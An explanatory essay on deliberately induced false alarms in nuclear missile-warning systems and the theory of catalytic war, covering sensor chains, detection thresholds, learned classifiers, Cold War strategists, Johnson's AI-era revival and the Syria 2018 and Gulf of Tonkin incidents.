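# Deliberately induced false alarms and catalytic war: deceiving automated attack warning

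## How does a warning system decide that an attack is under way?

An attack warning system is a state's network of sensors, computers and trained staff meant to detect incoming missiles before they land. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first ones during the Cold War. The United States and Russia still run theirs, and China is building its own. These systems sometimes produce false alarms. The best-known were accidents caused by a training tape, a faulty chip and sunlight on high clouds.

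Someone outside a warning system can also deliberately cause it to warn of an attack that is not happening. This is an *induced false alarm*, and whoever causes it is the *instigator*, which could be a rival, an ally, another state or a non-state group. The *warned state* is the one whose system raises the alarm, and the *accused state* is the one that appears to be attacking. Cold War strategists worried about *catalytic war*, a war between two powers that a third party sets off on purpose. A convincing false alarm could conceivably start one. A newer worry is that armed forces have begun to use programs that learn from examples to help sort sensor data, and researchers have repeatedly fooled such programs in the laboratory.

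How much of this is dangerous in practice depends on what lies between a sensor and a head of government. This section uses the American system as its example because it is by far the best documented.

### From the plume to the president

A long-range ballistic missile burns its engines for only the first few minutes of flight, but the exhaust is hot enough for infrared sensors on satellites in high orbits to detect it from tens of thousands of kilometres away. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the first American constellation to do this, the Defense Support Program, began in 1970 and ended in September 2026, when the Space Force retired the program's last two satellites. A newer constellation, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), continues the work. Infrared sensors respond to heat from any source, and the old satellites also detected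 forest fires and volcanic eruptions (Albon, 2026).

Once the missile's engines stop, the plume is gone and ground radars become the main source of information. A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes to measure an object's position and speed, which are used to predict its point of impact. Ordinary radars cannot see over the horizon, so they detect a missile from another continent only when much of its flight is over. In September 2025, Space Operations Command listed the equipment of Mission Delta 4, the American unit in Colorado that does this work, as three constellations of infrared satellites and two types of ground radar.

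Software then picks out signals that stand out from the background, joins successive signals into a track, and classifies the track as a missile or something else. It also correlates tracks, which means working out whether a satellite's track and a radar's track belong to the same object.

In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), Rana Agahi of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research and advocacy group in Washington, describes the present arrangement as semi-automated, in which machines detect and track, and human operators interpret the data. Several commands share the task, as the nominee to lead US Strategic Command explained in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command, conducts aerospace warning; US Space Command manages the sensors worldwide; and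 Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, assesses missile threats. If officers judge a report credible, they bring the president into a conference call, and only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons.

Detecting the attack, assessing it, deciding on a response, and sending and carrying out the order must all happen within the missile's flight time. An intercontinental missile takes roughly 30 minutes between Russia and the United States. A missile from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15 minutes, or less. The other steps leave the president perhaps ten minutes to decide if the missile is intercontinental, and almost no time if it comes from a nearby submarine.

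The shortage of time matters most under a policy of *launch on warning*, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack and before its warheads arrive. The usual motive is to use land-based missiles before the enemy can destroy them in their silos. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) points out that such policies are also one way for leaders to "tie their hands", because a threat is easier to believe when whoever makes it has little room to back down. A government that launches on warning must decide before it can see whether anything explodes, whereas one that intends to wait for the first explosions can believe a false warning for half an hour without firing by mistake.

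### Misses and false alarms

A sensor produces a measurement, such as the brightness of a spot, rather than a plain yes or no. Someone therefore has to choose a detection threshold, the level above which the system reports a launch. Four outcomes are then possible.

| | A launch is happening | No launch is happening |
|---|---|---|
| System reports a launch | Hit | False alarm |
| System reports nothing | Miss | Correct rejection |

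An invented example shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed launches. Suppose a sensor gives every event a score. Harmless events average 50 and real launches average 80, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. Here is what happens to 10,000 harmless events and 1,000 launches.

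| Threshold | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 13 | 500 |
| 70 | 228 | 159 |
| 60 | 1,587 | 23 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 catches nearly all the launches that were missed at 80, but it multiplies the false alarms by more than a hundred. With this sensor, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a sensor whose two curves are further apart, or extra information from another source.

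Engineers seem to have set the first threshold low and accepted many false reports, as one would expect when missing a nuclear attack could destroy the state. Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one, according to Sodders in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an official article from autumn 2023. This implies about five real events a month. Sodders calls the rest "false alarms", but nearly all of them are candidate tracks that never get beyond the operators' screens. The false alarms that matter for war are those that also get through every later stage.

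### Two sensors, and an adversary

The main source of extra information is a second sensor that works on a different physical principle. *Dual phenomenology* is the rule that both kinds of sensor, in practice infrared and radar, must confirm an attack. A forest fire gives off infrared but returns no radar echo moving at several kilometres a second, and a radar fault does not produce a hot exhaust plume for the infrared sensor to detect.

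A system could use two of the invented sensors, both with thresholds of 60, and require both to report before anyone calls an event a launch. If their errors are independent, the chance that a harmless event passes both is 0.159 × 0.159, or about 2.5 per cent, which gives 252 false alarms in 10,000 harmless events. The system would miss 45 launches in 1,000, because it misses a launch whenever either sensor does. A single sensor set at 70 gives about as many false alarms and more than three times as many misses. However, the second sensor adds delay, because radar confirmation of an intercontinental missile arrives many minutes after the infrared report.

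That calculation depends on the two errors being independent. This is a fair assumption for chance errors, since a fire in Siberia does not make a radar in Alaska malfunction. But an instigator who understood the rule would try to cause both errors at once, and multiplying their probabilities would then no longer be valid. Causing both is much harder than fooling one sensor, but how hard depends on engineering and access, not on the odds of a coincidence.

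Accidental and induced alarms differ even more sharply in their timing. Suppose that a serious accidental alarm happens once in ten years, and that two weeks of those ten years are an acute crisis. If the alarm falls at random, the chance that it falls in the crisis is 2 in 520, or about 0.4 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, because forces move around more in a crisis and sensors have more activity to misread. An instigator, by contrast, chooses when to cause the alarm, and would presumably wait for those two weeks, when the warned state already half expects an attack.

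An instigator may also be able to make the alarm look like a real attack. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, disbelieved a report of five American missiles partly because five seemed too few for a real attack. Staff have so far always recognised accidental alarms in time, but those alarms were not designed to look plausible, so the record is a weaker guide to induced alarms than it first appears.

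### Written rules and learned ones

A *classifier* is a program that assigns sensor data to a category such as "missile" or "not a missile". The older way to build one is to write the rule by hand, for example that an object counts as a missile if it climbs faster than a set speed and stays hot for longer than a set time. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) notes that militaries have used such if-then systems for decades, including in nuclear operations. These systems are dependable in predictable settings but often do badly in situations their designers did not foresee.

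A *learned classifier* gets its rule from examples. Engineers collect past tracks, label each one real or false, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match the labels. Nobody writes the rule down. In a neural network, the most common design today, the rule is spread over thousands or millions of numbers, and an engineer who reads them learns very little about why the program classified a particular track as real or false.

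Messmer (2025) warns in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that a neural network's decision cannot necessarily be replicated. This is true of chatbots, which pick their words partly at random, but less so of a classifier that is no longer being trained, which normally gives the same answer to the same input. The classifier's answer is still hard to explain, and an officer with three minutes to challenge it needs an explanation.

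On a graph of speed against altitude, each object in the sky is a point. The *decision boundary* is the line that separates the points the program classifies as missiles from the rest. If a hand-written rule has one cut-off for speed and one for altitude, its boundary is two straight lines that meet at a corner, and the engineer who set the cut-offs knows where the lines are. A learned boundary can bend in any direction. It also has too many dimensions to draw, because each feature of the track that the program uses adds one. The detection threshold is the simplest decision boundary, since it divides a single scale.

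Training fixes the boundary between attack and non-attack only where there are examples. Missile tests and regional wars supply many examples of single launches, but nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack. Messmer argues that a system trained on other crises would be more likely to miss or misread the signals of a nuclear one. Where examples are missing, the boundary's position is an accident of training. Someone trying to deceive the system can exploit this by crafting an input that falls on the wrong side, which researchers call an adversarial example. Horowitz and colleagues counted this weakness among their reasons for judging neural networks too immature to run nuclear operations without human control.

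### Machine learning in missile warning in 2026

Judging by the public record, the American warning chain currently depends less on learned classifiers than people might think from the headlines, but that record has gaps on important points.

The clearest case is a false-track filter proposed by a Space Systems Command team and developed by Northrop Grumman. It analyses dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and sorts real events from false ones before an operator sees them. Sodders reports that in a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the method cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding any real events. At the ratio given above, that would leave about 240 false tracks for each real one.

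The perfect score on real events deserves some caution because the article does not give the share of trial tracks that were real. If the mixture matched daily operations, only about 83 were real, and zero misses in 83 is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3.5 per cent. The team may well have included a larger share of real launches, which would make the result stronger.

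It is unclear whether the filter is in service. Sodders gave early 2025 as the target for operational acceptance, and Reim also reported, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, that it would start work in the SBIRS ground stations that year. No public confirmation seems to have followed, and in November 2026 Agahi still described what the software could do "if successful". The Space Force did publicly accept new ground software for its infrared satellites in September 2025. Space Operations Command praised the new software's speed, accuracy, automation and defences against cyberattack, but did not mention machine learning.

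A filter of this type can only remove tracks, so its characteristic mistake is to miss a real one. It could still affect an induced alarm, because operators who see a fifth as many false tracks may check the remaining tracks less carefully.

Other projects are still plans. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to Peck (2026), *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, the system would combine radar, video, satellite imagery and classified reports into alerts, each with a confidence score, within five seconds of receiving the data and preferably within two. The alerts would go to analysts, to people supervising a largely automatic process, or straight into "automated workflows", where they could be used without a human examining them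 first. The request covers space and missile threats in general and is not a plan for nuclear launch. Senior officers also want AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

Informed observers differ in emphasis on AI in nuclear command. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that it is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They see some progress in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear communications, but most of the department's AI effort goes into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear security, takes a more urgent tone in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026). It says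 AI is already used for intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise, and could therefore affect how leaders interpret a warning.

The two accounts are compatible. An intelligence summary drafted by a language model can affect how an officer later interprets a radar track, even if the radar software has not changed since the 1990s. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative takes its examples of current use from conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, and it describes only what could happen with warnings.

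Agahi discusses two ideas that are further off and have no announced programme. One is software that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with a library of known missiles. The other is software that would spot a failing sensor from odd patterns in its readings. Both would help against accidental false alarms, and the first would also help against a crude deception. But if an instigator could copy a known signature, the match with the library would make the fake launch more credible.

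There is much less public evidence about Russia and China. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic retaliation system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once somebody switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was none, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. A false report of missiles in flight would therefore not have been enough to trigger Perimeter, which required both signs of an explosion and a lost link to the leadership.

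China made its clearest official statement in November 2024, when it publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step, and Messmer would like every nuclear-armed state to join. The agreement covers the decision to launch, but not a classifier that selects which tracks an officer sees or attaches a confidence score to them.

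## What is catalytic war, and why was it thought unlikely?

The term "catalytic war", which strategists were using by 1960, comes from chemistry. A catalyst sets off a reaction between other substances and is itself unchanged, much as the third party that starts a catalytic war hopes to stay out of the fighting. During the Cold War, the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, as the political scientist James Johnson writes in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy.

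Novelists described catalytic wars in more detail than analysts did. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* (1957), Albania bombs Naples, an unknown attacker bombs Tel Aviv, Egypt bombs Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who wrote about bargaining and nuclear strategy, retold this plot in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) and suspected that it was too easy. He complained that people could readily imagine accidents and mischief but rarely traced the steps from there to a war.

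### Accidents, decisions and the urge to strike first

Schelling's account starts from the premise that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A stray missile, a false alarm or a third party's mischief can frighten a government, but someone still has to order the attack. Schelling therefore treated accidental war as a problem of deterrence, and asked what would make a government that does not want a war decide to start one.

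The prospect of retaliation normally deters such a government from attacking, because it can avoid war by holding back. After an alarm, it has to consider that the other side may already have started a war, which would be worse than one it started itself. If striking first would destroy many of the enemy's missiles on the ground, attacking can then look like the cautious choice.

Whether a false alarm leads to war therefore depends on how much a government gains by striking first. Schelling wrote that the crucial premise behind the idea of accidental war is that both sides see an enormous advantage in starting, and that each knows the other sees it too. If striking an hour earlier brings no advantage, a government that receives an alarm can wait for better evidence.

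The comparison in Schelling's article can be written as a formula, though the article doesn't include one. Let F be what the government would lose in a war that it starts, S what it would lose in a war that the other side starts, and p the probability that the attack is real. If the government strikes, it loses F whether or not the attack is real. If it waits, it loses S if the attack is real and nothing if it is not, so its expected loss is p × S. Striking looks better when p is greater than F/S.

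In an invented example, if striking first would cut the government's losses from 100 to 60, an instigator would have to convince it that an attack was more than 60 per cent likely before it would strike. Striking first reduces losses much less if both sides' forces can survive an attack. If it cut losses only from 100 to 95, the government would have to be more than 95 per cent sure.

Suppose that an alarm is a hundred times more likely during an attack than at other times. On a quiet day, the government might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000, and the alarm would raise this to about 1 per cent. In a crisis, it might put the chance at 1 in 20, and the same alarm would raise this to 84 per cent. A government with vulnerable forces would strike at 84 per cent but not at 1 per cent, while a government whose forces could survive an attack would not strike in either case.

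Real leaders do not make such calculations when their country is at stake, and a leader who thinks starting a nuclear war is worse than suffering one would not strike however likely an attack seemed. But the calculation explains why Schelling saw no general danger from mischief. The instigator needs an existing crisis and two states that would each gain by striking first.

### How the fear spreads to the other side

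A false alarm at first frightens only the warned state. The accused state knows it is not attacking, but it cannot be sure that the warned state knows this. If it learns of the alarm, it has to consider that the warned state may be about to strike, which gives it a reason to strike first. Schelling stressed that each side attributes to the other the urgency it feels itself, so a false alarm in one country can put both under pressure.

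The American strategist Herman Kahn (1960) described how this could happen without anyone firing a shot. A government with an ambiguous warning might take a sensible, temporary precaution, such as sending its bombers into the air so that they cannot be caught on the ground. The other side mistakes the bombers for the start of an attack and makes a defensive move of its own, which the first government takes as confirmation of the original warning. Kahn thought this chain of self-fulfilling prophecies was more dangerous than the false alarm itself.

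The Soviet government raised the same problem in April 1958, when its delegate Arkady Sobolev complained to the UN Security Council that American bombers took off on false alarms. He asked what would happen if Soviet bombers did the same and the two fleets met over the Arctic.

Game theorists later put such reasoning into equations. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, credits Schelling with what was apparently the first substantial application of game theory to international strategy. Schelling modeled two sides that each worry the other will attack irrationally, and traced what both would do as the worry grew. O'Neill also describes a 1989 model by the economist Barry Nalebuff, in which one government's estimate that the other will strike depends on how strongly the other expects to be struck. An outside event, such as the one a catalytic instigator would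 try to create, pushes both estimates up until they settle at a new level.

A much simpler version shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that whenever one government's estimate of the chance it is being attacked rises by one percentage point, the other's rises by half a point. An alarm that directly adds 10 points to the warned state's estimate then raises it by about 13 in total, because each state reacts to the other's increase. The accused state's estimate rises by about 7 points, even though its own sensors have detected nothing. If each government instead reacts by nine-tenths of a point, the same alarm adds about 53 points to the warned state's estimate and 47 to the accused state's.

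How strongly each side reacts to the other's fear matters most in this version, and Schelling's argument implies that this depends largely on whether their weapons are vulnerable. He therefore distinguished forces prone to accidents from forces prone to accidental war. Keeping some bombers permanently in the air may well cause more crashes and more false alarms abroad. But those bombers would survive a surprise attack, so their government has less reason to act on a doubtful warning, and the other side has less reason to fear that it will.

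Threats of retaliation can also encourage an attack, because some of what makes an enemy afraid to attack also makes him afraid to wait. Missiles that can survive an attack and hit back deter him from starting a war, but missiles that are useful only if their owner fires first give him a reason to attack before they are launched.

### Kahn's anonymous attack and his arranged accident

In *Some Problems in the Near Future*, an extract from *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, Kahn (1962) listed ten dangers of a world in which many countries had nuclear weapons. Two of them involve someone staging an incident and are easy to confuse.

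Kahn's entry on "Catalytic and Anonymous War" is about a hidden third party. In his example, missiles from submarines destroy two of a country's cities, and the country cannot tell which of several navies fired them. Kahn noticed that a third party runs less risk when the victim already has an obvious suspect to blame. He added that with bombs small enough to fit in a suitcase, even private groups might start a war between two states.

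The other entry concerns what Kahn called "arranged accidents". A large power that wants to attack a small country needs an excuse, but it is hard to make a small country look dangerous enough. Once the small country has nuclear weapons, the large power can arrange or fake the firing of one of that country's missiles. It can then issue an ultimatum, retaliate or forcibly disarm the small country, and many onlookers will approve.

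In a catalytic war, the instigator wants to stay out of the fighting and has to deceive at least one of the governments that will fight. In an arranged accident, the instigator is one of the two sides, and the people it has to deceive are mostly onlookers. The difference matters for an induced false alarm because officers who check alarms carefully can protect a government that someone else is trying to fool, but they are little use if their own leaders ordered the deception and want the world to believe it.

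Neither entry quite describes an induced false alarm. In Kahn's anonymous attack the missiles are real, and the victim is wrong only about who sent them. The counterfeit launch comes closer, but Kahn did not say how anyone would fake it or whether a warning system would be involved.

Kahn also used the term more loosely in *Thinking About the Unthinkable*. Wohlstetter (2010), summarizing Kahn's books in *Herman Kahn*, reports that he divided wars into four types: by inadvertence, by miscalculation, by calculation and by catalysis, with the First World War as an example of the last. That war fits the definition only partly. The assassins of 1914 set off a war between great powers, but Austria-Hungary did not mistake them for agents of Russia or France. Serbia, where they got their weapons, was the first country attacked, so the catalyst was not left unchanged.

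Political scientists also use "catalytic" for a different strategy, in which a weak state relies on its nuclear programme to draw in a powerful patron. In the 1980s, South Africa planned to reveal its bombs to Western governments if it came under serious threat, hoping they would step in. Unlike the instigator of a catalytic war, such a state wants its patron to know who is sending the message, and it wants protection, preferably without a war.

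The political scientist John Mearsheimer gave the name *bait and bleed* to luring two rivals into a long war so that they exhaust each other. In 1791 Catherine the Great told her secretary that she wanted to involve Vienna and Berlin in French affairs so that her own hands would be free. Encouragement might be enough, so she did not need to hide her role or fake an attack. However, her plan required a long war, and a nuclear exchange would probably be short.

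| | Who would fight | Who must be deceived | What the instigator wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalytic war | Two other powers | At least one of them | To harm or use them while staying out |
| Arranged accident | The instigator and a small power | Mainly onlookers | An excuse to attack |
| Drawing in a patron | Perhaps nobody | Nobody | Protection |
| Bait and bleed | Two rivals | Not necessarily anybody | A long war that weakens both |

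### Why strategists discounted it

Even those who wrote about catalytic war never ranked it high in likelihood. In 1960 Kahn listed five ways a war could start, roughly from most to least likely in his view, and put catalytic war last. He put accidental war first, but only because he thought the others were even less likely. He said that nobody could estimate the risk of accidental war realistically, but that it would be hard to convince him it was more than 1 in 10 a year.

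Catalytic war did get some academic attention of its own, including an eighteen-page article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962). But in *On Escalation and Deterrence* (1961), Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, observed that writers on deterrence tended to add it as an afterthought. Pool thought that escalation from a smaller war was by far the most important danger. He reasoned that neither superpower could hope to escape terrible retaliation, so neither was likely to use its strategic weapons unless it felt an overwhelming danger. He expected such dangers to arise only during more limited struggles.

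If Pool was right, an instigator could not start a nuclear war where there was no existing conflict. It could still make an existing conflict worse, which Kahn also included in his description of catalytic war. Pool added that even a moderately good chance of restraint was not enough when the stakes were this high.

The idea was discounted mainly because both superpowers were acquiring weapons that could survive a surprise attack. The first American submarine with Polaris missiles went on patrol in November 1960, two months after Schelling's article first appeared. A government with missiles hidden at sea does not have to decide within minutes whether an alarm is real. Kahn chose the same kind of submarine for his anonymous attack. It made such an attack conceivable, but it also gave the victim time to find out who was responsible.

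Survivable weapons let a government wait before retaliating, which protects it even more against a false alarm than against a real explosion. After a real explosion, waiting may help the government identify the attacker, but the city is still gone and the public still wants revenge. A false alarm is exposed when no missiles arrive, so an instigator who relies on it alone has to provoke a decision to launch within the missiles' supposed flight time.

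The instigator would also have found it hard to stay anonymous. In 1962 only four countries had tested a nuclear weapon, and even today only about half a dozen can fire nuclear ballistic missiles from submarines. A country that tried this trick would be on a short list of suspects, and could expect retaliation from the victim and perhaps from the wrongly accused state as well. Kahn was worried because he assumed the list would grow. He imagined bombs cheap enough for private groups, perhaps $100,000 each, and thought the world might have thirty or forty years before the system broke down. More than sixty years later, nine countries have nuclear weapons and no private group is known to have one.

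Direct contact between the two powers was the other obstacle to catalytic war. In 1960 Schelling proposed a reassurance process for accidents and for mischief by third parties. One government would tell the other that something had happened, ask it to hold still until the situation was clearer, and make clear that it was not treating the incident as an attack. Each side would only need to convince the other that it was not about to strike, and neither would need to find the culprit.

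The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link in 1963. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. An instigator would therefore have to deceive two governments that could contact each other directly and had agreed to share such warnings.

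Schelling thought one difficulty would remain after the first telephone call. If both sides have put their forces on high alert, each is safe while it stays ready, but whichever relaxes first gives the other a good opportunity to attack. Misunderstandings and false alarms are also more likely on high alert, and both sides take them more seriously. Schelling wanted the two governments to work out in advance how they would stand down together, possibly with observers from each side. Without such a plan, an alarm that didn't start a war could still leave both sides more vulnerable to the next alarm.

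He also thought that a war might be easier to stop if both sides suspected a mistake, because they would want revenge less and care more about limiting the damage. Stopping it would require forces that could hold back and leaders who could send more complicated orders than "go". Kahn was coming to a similar view. According to Wohlstetter, he argued in 1965 that nuclear powers with reliable command systems would probably be extraordinarily cautious and avoid responding blindly even to a deliberate attack.

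None of this proves that catalytic war was impossible. It never happened, but that is weak evidence unless somebody tried to start one and failed, and a serious attempt might have remained secret. The Cold War arguments that it was unlikely were also mainly about the two superpowers, and they apply less well to countries with a few vulnerable missiles and poor communications.

### Johnson's revival: changing what the two sides believe

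In *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, Johnson (2021) set out to revive an idea that he acknowledged many considered unworkable. He argues that a third party can now set two nuclear powers against each other by influencing what they believe, without acquiring a nuclear weapon or building a crude radioactive device, and that artificial intelligence is making this easier.

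This removes the condition that Kahn's version depended on. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), an admiring review of Johnson's later book *AI and the Bomb*, points out that the danger no longer requires more countries to get the bomb. The instigator uses arsenals that other countries already have. There are then many more possible instigators, and the victim can no longer narrow the search to a few nuclear powers.

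In his summary for the Modern War Institute, Johnson gives several reasons why such influence might work. Modern command systems collect more data than officers can check, and they contain more automated parts and connections through which an intruder might enter. People under stress rely on quick intuition, tend to see what they already expect and may trust a machine too much. Forged video and audio are getting better and cheaper. Johnson expects leaders in a crisis between rivals to assume the worst and spend less effort finding out who was behind an attack.

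He also describes a "double-sided" attack, in which the instigator targets both states and makes each believe the other is responsible. This removes one obstacle in Schelling's account, because the accused state no longer starts out calm and innocent. In the model above, where each government reacts by half a point to each point of the other's fear, an alarm of 10 points on one side raised the two estimates by 13 and 7. Alarms of 10 points on both sides would raise each estimate by 20.

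A double-sided attack also has a weakness. If each government calls the other to complain, each knows that the accusation against itself is false, so each has a reason to ask whether someone has fooled the other. It might still decide that the other government is inventing a pretext for war, but it has a clue that it would not have had in a one-sided attack. The instigator also has to carry out two deceptions without being caught.

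Johnson illustrates his argument with three fictional scenarios. In the first, a non-state group mounts a cyber operation against two nuclear states, using manipulated data, spoofing or other deception, and one of them launches a pre-emptive attack on the other. In the second, a third party floods social media and open-source intelligence sites with fake evidence, such as satellite images, that one state's mobile missile launchers are on the move. A rival state cannot verify the evidence, but its commanders press for a response, and it strikes. In the third, a state hires hackers to make a fake video of a rival's generals plotting an attack, and leaks it into the intelligence system of a second rival, which attacks first.

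In Johnson's second scenario, titled "Cyberterrorism vs. Nuclear Early Warning System", the false evidence is about preparations on the ground, and nobody deceives a missile-warning satellite or radar. The third scenario also works through intelligence analysis rather than attack warning. Only the first could include an induced false alarm, as one of several possible methods. The difference matters because a government that receives a report of moving launchers does not face a thirty-minute deadline. It can look again with its own satellites, although mobile launchers are hard to find, and it can ask the other side.

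### What the revival rests on

Johnson does cite real events. In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. The Israeli defence ministry then said that the report was false. This is good evidence that a crude fake story can reach a minister and provoke a public threat, but much weaker evidence that one could start a war, because the minister only tweeted and a denial was enough to answer him.

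His other examples are further from a nuclear decision. In 2014 residents of a Louisiana parish received fake text messages about toxic fumes from an explosion at a chemical plant, and fake news sites and a video repeated the story. In 2017 a fabricated video on Russian social media appeared to show an American B-52 dropping a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania. Johnson does not report that either incident misled a military command. He also mentions a false report of a Soviet attack that the United States took seriously during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but presents it as a failure of American checks, not as the work of a third party.

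There is therefore fairly good evidence that people plant false reports, that the reports spread quickly, and that officials sometimes believe them. In each of his scenarios, Johnson simply assumes that a government then decides to attack, which is the decision Schelling said analysts had to explain. Johnson could have given the attacking state vulnerable missiles, or a reason to think that an hour's delay would be fatal. He mentions such pressures elsewhere in the article, along with launch on warning, but does not work out how strong they would have to be.

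Johnson writes three times that some outcome is easy, or not difficult, to imagine. It is, but that is a poor guide to how likely the outcome is. Each extra detail makes a scenario more vivid but adds another way for it to fail. Johnson concedes part of this. After the second scenario, he notes that technical countermeasures might expose the forgery in time, or that the accused state might reassure the other through a back channel. He also thinks that an attack on early-warning systems would probably be beyond less sophisticated groups today. He expects AI to make such attacks easier for them, but doesn't show by how much.

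*AI and the Bomb* opens with another invented case. According to Arms Control Today, it is a war between China and the United States in June 2025 that lasts less than two hours and kills millions, and afterwards nobody on either side can explain what happened. The story was not a forecast, so the fact that no such war took place hardly counts against the book. Johnson has defended the method in connection with a later article. The University of Aberdeen's *Dr James Johnson revisits stability-instability paradox in newly published article* quotes him as saying that fictional scenarios help policymakers "anticipate and prepare for (but not predict) change". This is a reasonable use for them, since a planner can use a scenario to decide which safeguard to test, though not to estimate how often it will be needed.

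Johnson's argument seems strongest against the Cold War point about anonymity, because a forged signal leaves no radioactive debris or missile track leading back to a launch site, and many more people could have sent it. His argument is much weaker against the point about survivable forces, because a false report, however convincing, doesn't make a submarine at sea any less safe. But the United States and Russia keep the option of launching their land-based missiles on warning, which brings back some of the haste that their submarines should make unnecessary.

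Leaders can still expose a forgery by telephone if both sides trust the line. But Johnson worries about crises in which communications are compromised, and leaders who have just seen a convincing fake may be less willing to believe a voice on the phone. He names North Korea, Pakistan and India as states that may have weaker command systems or greater fears for their survival. Missiles between India and Pakistan could also arrive within minutes, so a false alarm there would have to deceive leaders for much less than half an hour. By Schelling's reasoning, deception is more likely to start a war between countries like these than between the Cold War superpowers.

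## Has anyone set off a false alarm on purpose?

Four publicly known incidents come close to an induced false alarm. In two, armed forces fired on attackers who were not there, and someone in authority suspected electronic deception. In the other two, the deception is certain, but it consisted of a fake news story and two hacked phone apps, and it never reached a military sensor.

### Syria, April 2018

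On the night of 16 to 17 April 2018, Syrian air defence crews fired several missiles although there was no attack. State media announced that they had shot down missiles aimed at Shayrat, an air base in Homs province. A media outlet run by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group allied with the Syrian government, reported three more shot down near Damascus. According to DW's *Syrian media retracts claim of missile attack* (2018), a military source withdrew the story hours later, telling the state news agency that a false alarm had set off the sirens and the missiles and that there had been "no external attack on Syria".

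A commander in the military alliance backing the Syrian government gave Reuters another explanation, Gulf Times reported. Speaking anonymously, the commander blamed "a joint electronic attack" by Israel and the United States on the Syrian radar system and said Russian experts had dealt with the problem. If this is true, the false alarm was deliberately induced, and the crews acted on it.

The evidence that this false alarm was caused on purpose is thin. It comes from one unnamed officer, who had an obvious reason to blame an enemy attack rather than admit that crews had fired at nothing. The military source who admitted the false alarm did not blame anyone for it. Nobody has published radar recordings or a technical account. A state would call in Russian experts whether its Russian-made radar had been sabotaged or was just faulty.

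The American and Israeli replies don't settle the matter either. The Pentagon said it had no military activity "in that area at this time", but it was responding to reports of a missile strike, and an electronic operation doesn't have to take place near its target. An Israeli military spokesman told Reuters that Israel does not comment on such reports. *Syrian officer*, in The Times of Israel, instead reports that the spokesman was "not aware of such an incident".

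An ordinary mistake would also explain what happened. Syria had accused Israel of striking an air base on 9 April, and the United States, Britain and France had hit Syrian targets on 14 April. After two attacks in eight nights, the crews had good reason to expect another and would have believed a doubtful radar signal much more easily than in a quiet month. That made them easier to deceive, but also more likely to make a mistake without being deceived, so the timing doesn't help decide between the two explanations.

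The crews' reaction also produced what looked like proof of an attack. State television showed what it said was an intercepted missile, and a monitoring group reported large explosions near three air bases. Since nobody was attacking, the explosions presumably came from Syria's own missiles. The mistake did little harm because the missiles were defensive and the crews fired them over their own country.

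### The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

A false report of an attack had much more serious results in 1964. On 2 August, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, the crews of the *Maddox* and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, mistakenly reported another attack and fired at boats they believed were there. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam within hours. On 7 August Congress authorised him to use force in the region, and he relied on that vote as he widened the war.

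While the government was deciding what to do, the White House asked whether someone had faked the attack. The question went to Eugene Poteat, a CIA engineer whose group had put false aircraft on Soviet radar screens in Project PALLADIUM. In his 1999 memoir, *Engineering in the CIA*, Poteat recalls that his boss handed him fragments of the *Maddox*'s radar log and asked whether the boats were real or someone had spoofed the ship's radar.

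Poteat wanted to know about the weather, the visibility, the speed of the boats and any other ships or aircraft nearby. His boss returned without answers and told him to do his best, and soon. After what he calls a fretful hour, Poteat replied that he would have to take the radar operator's word that there were boats. The next morning he read in the *Washington Post* that the president had authorised the bombing.

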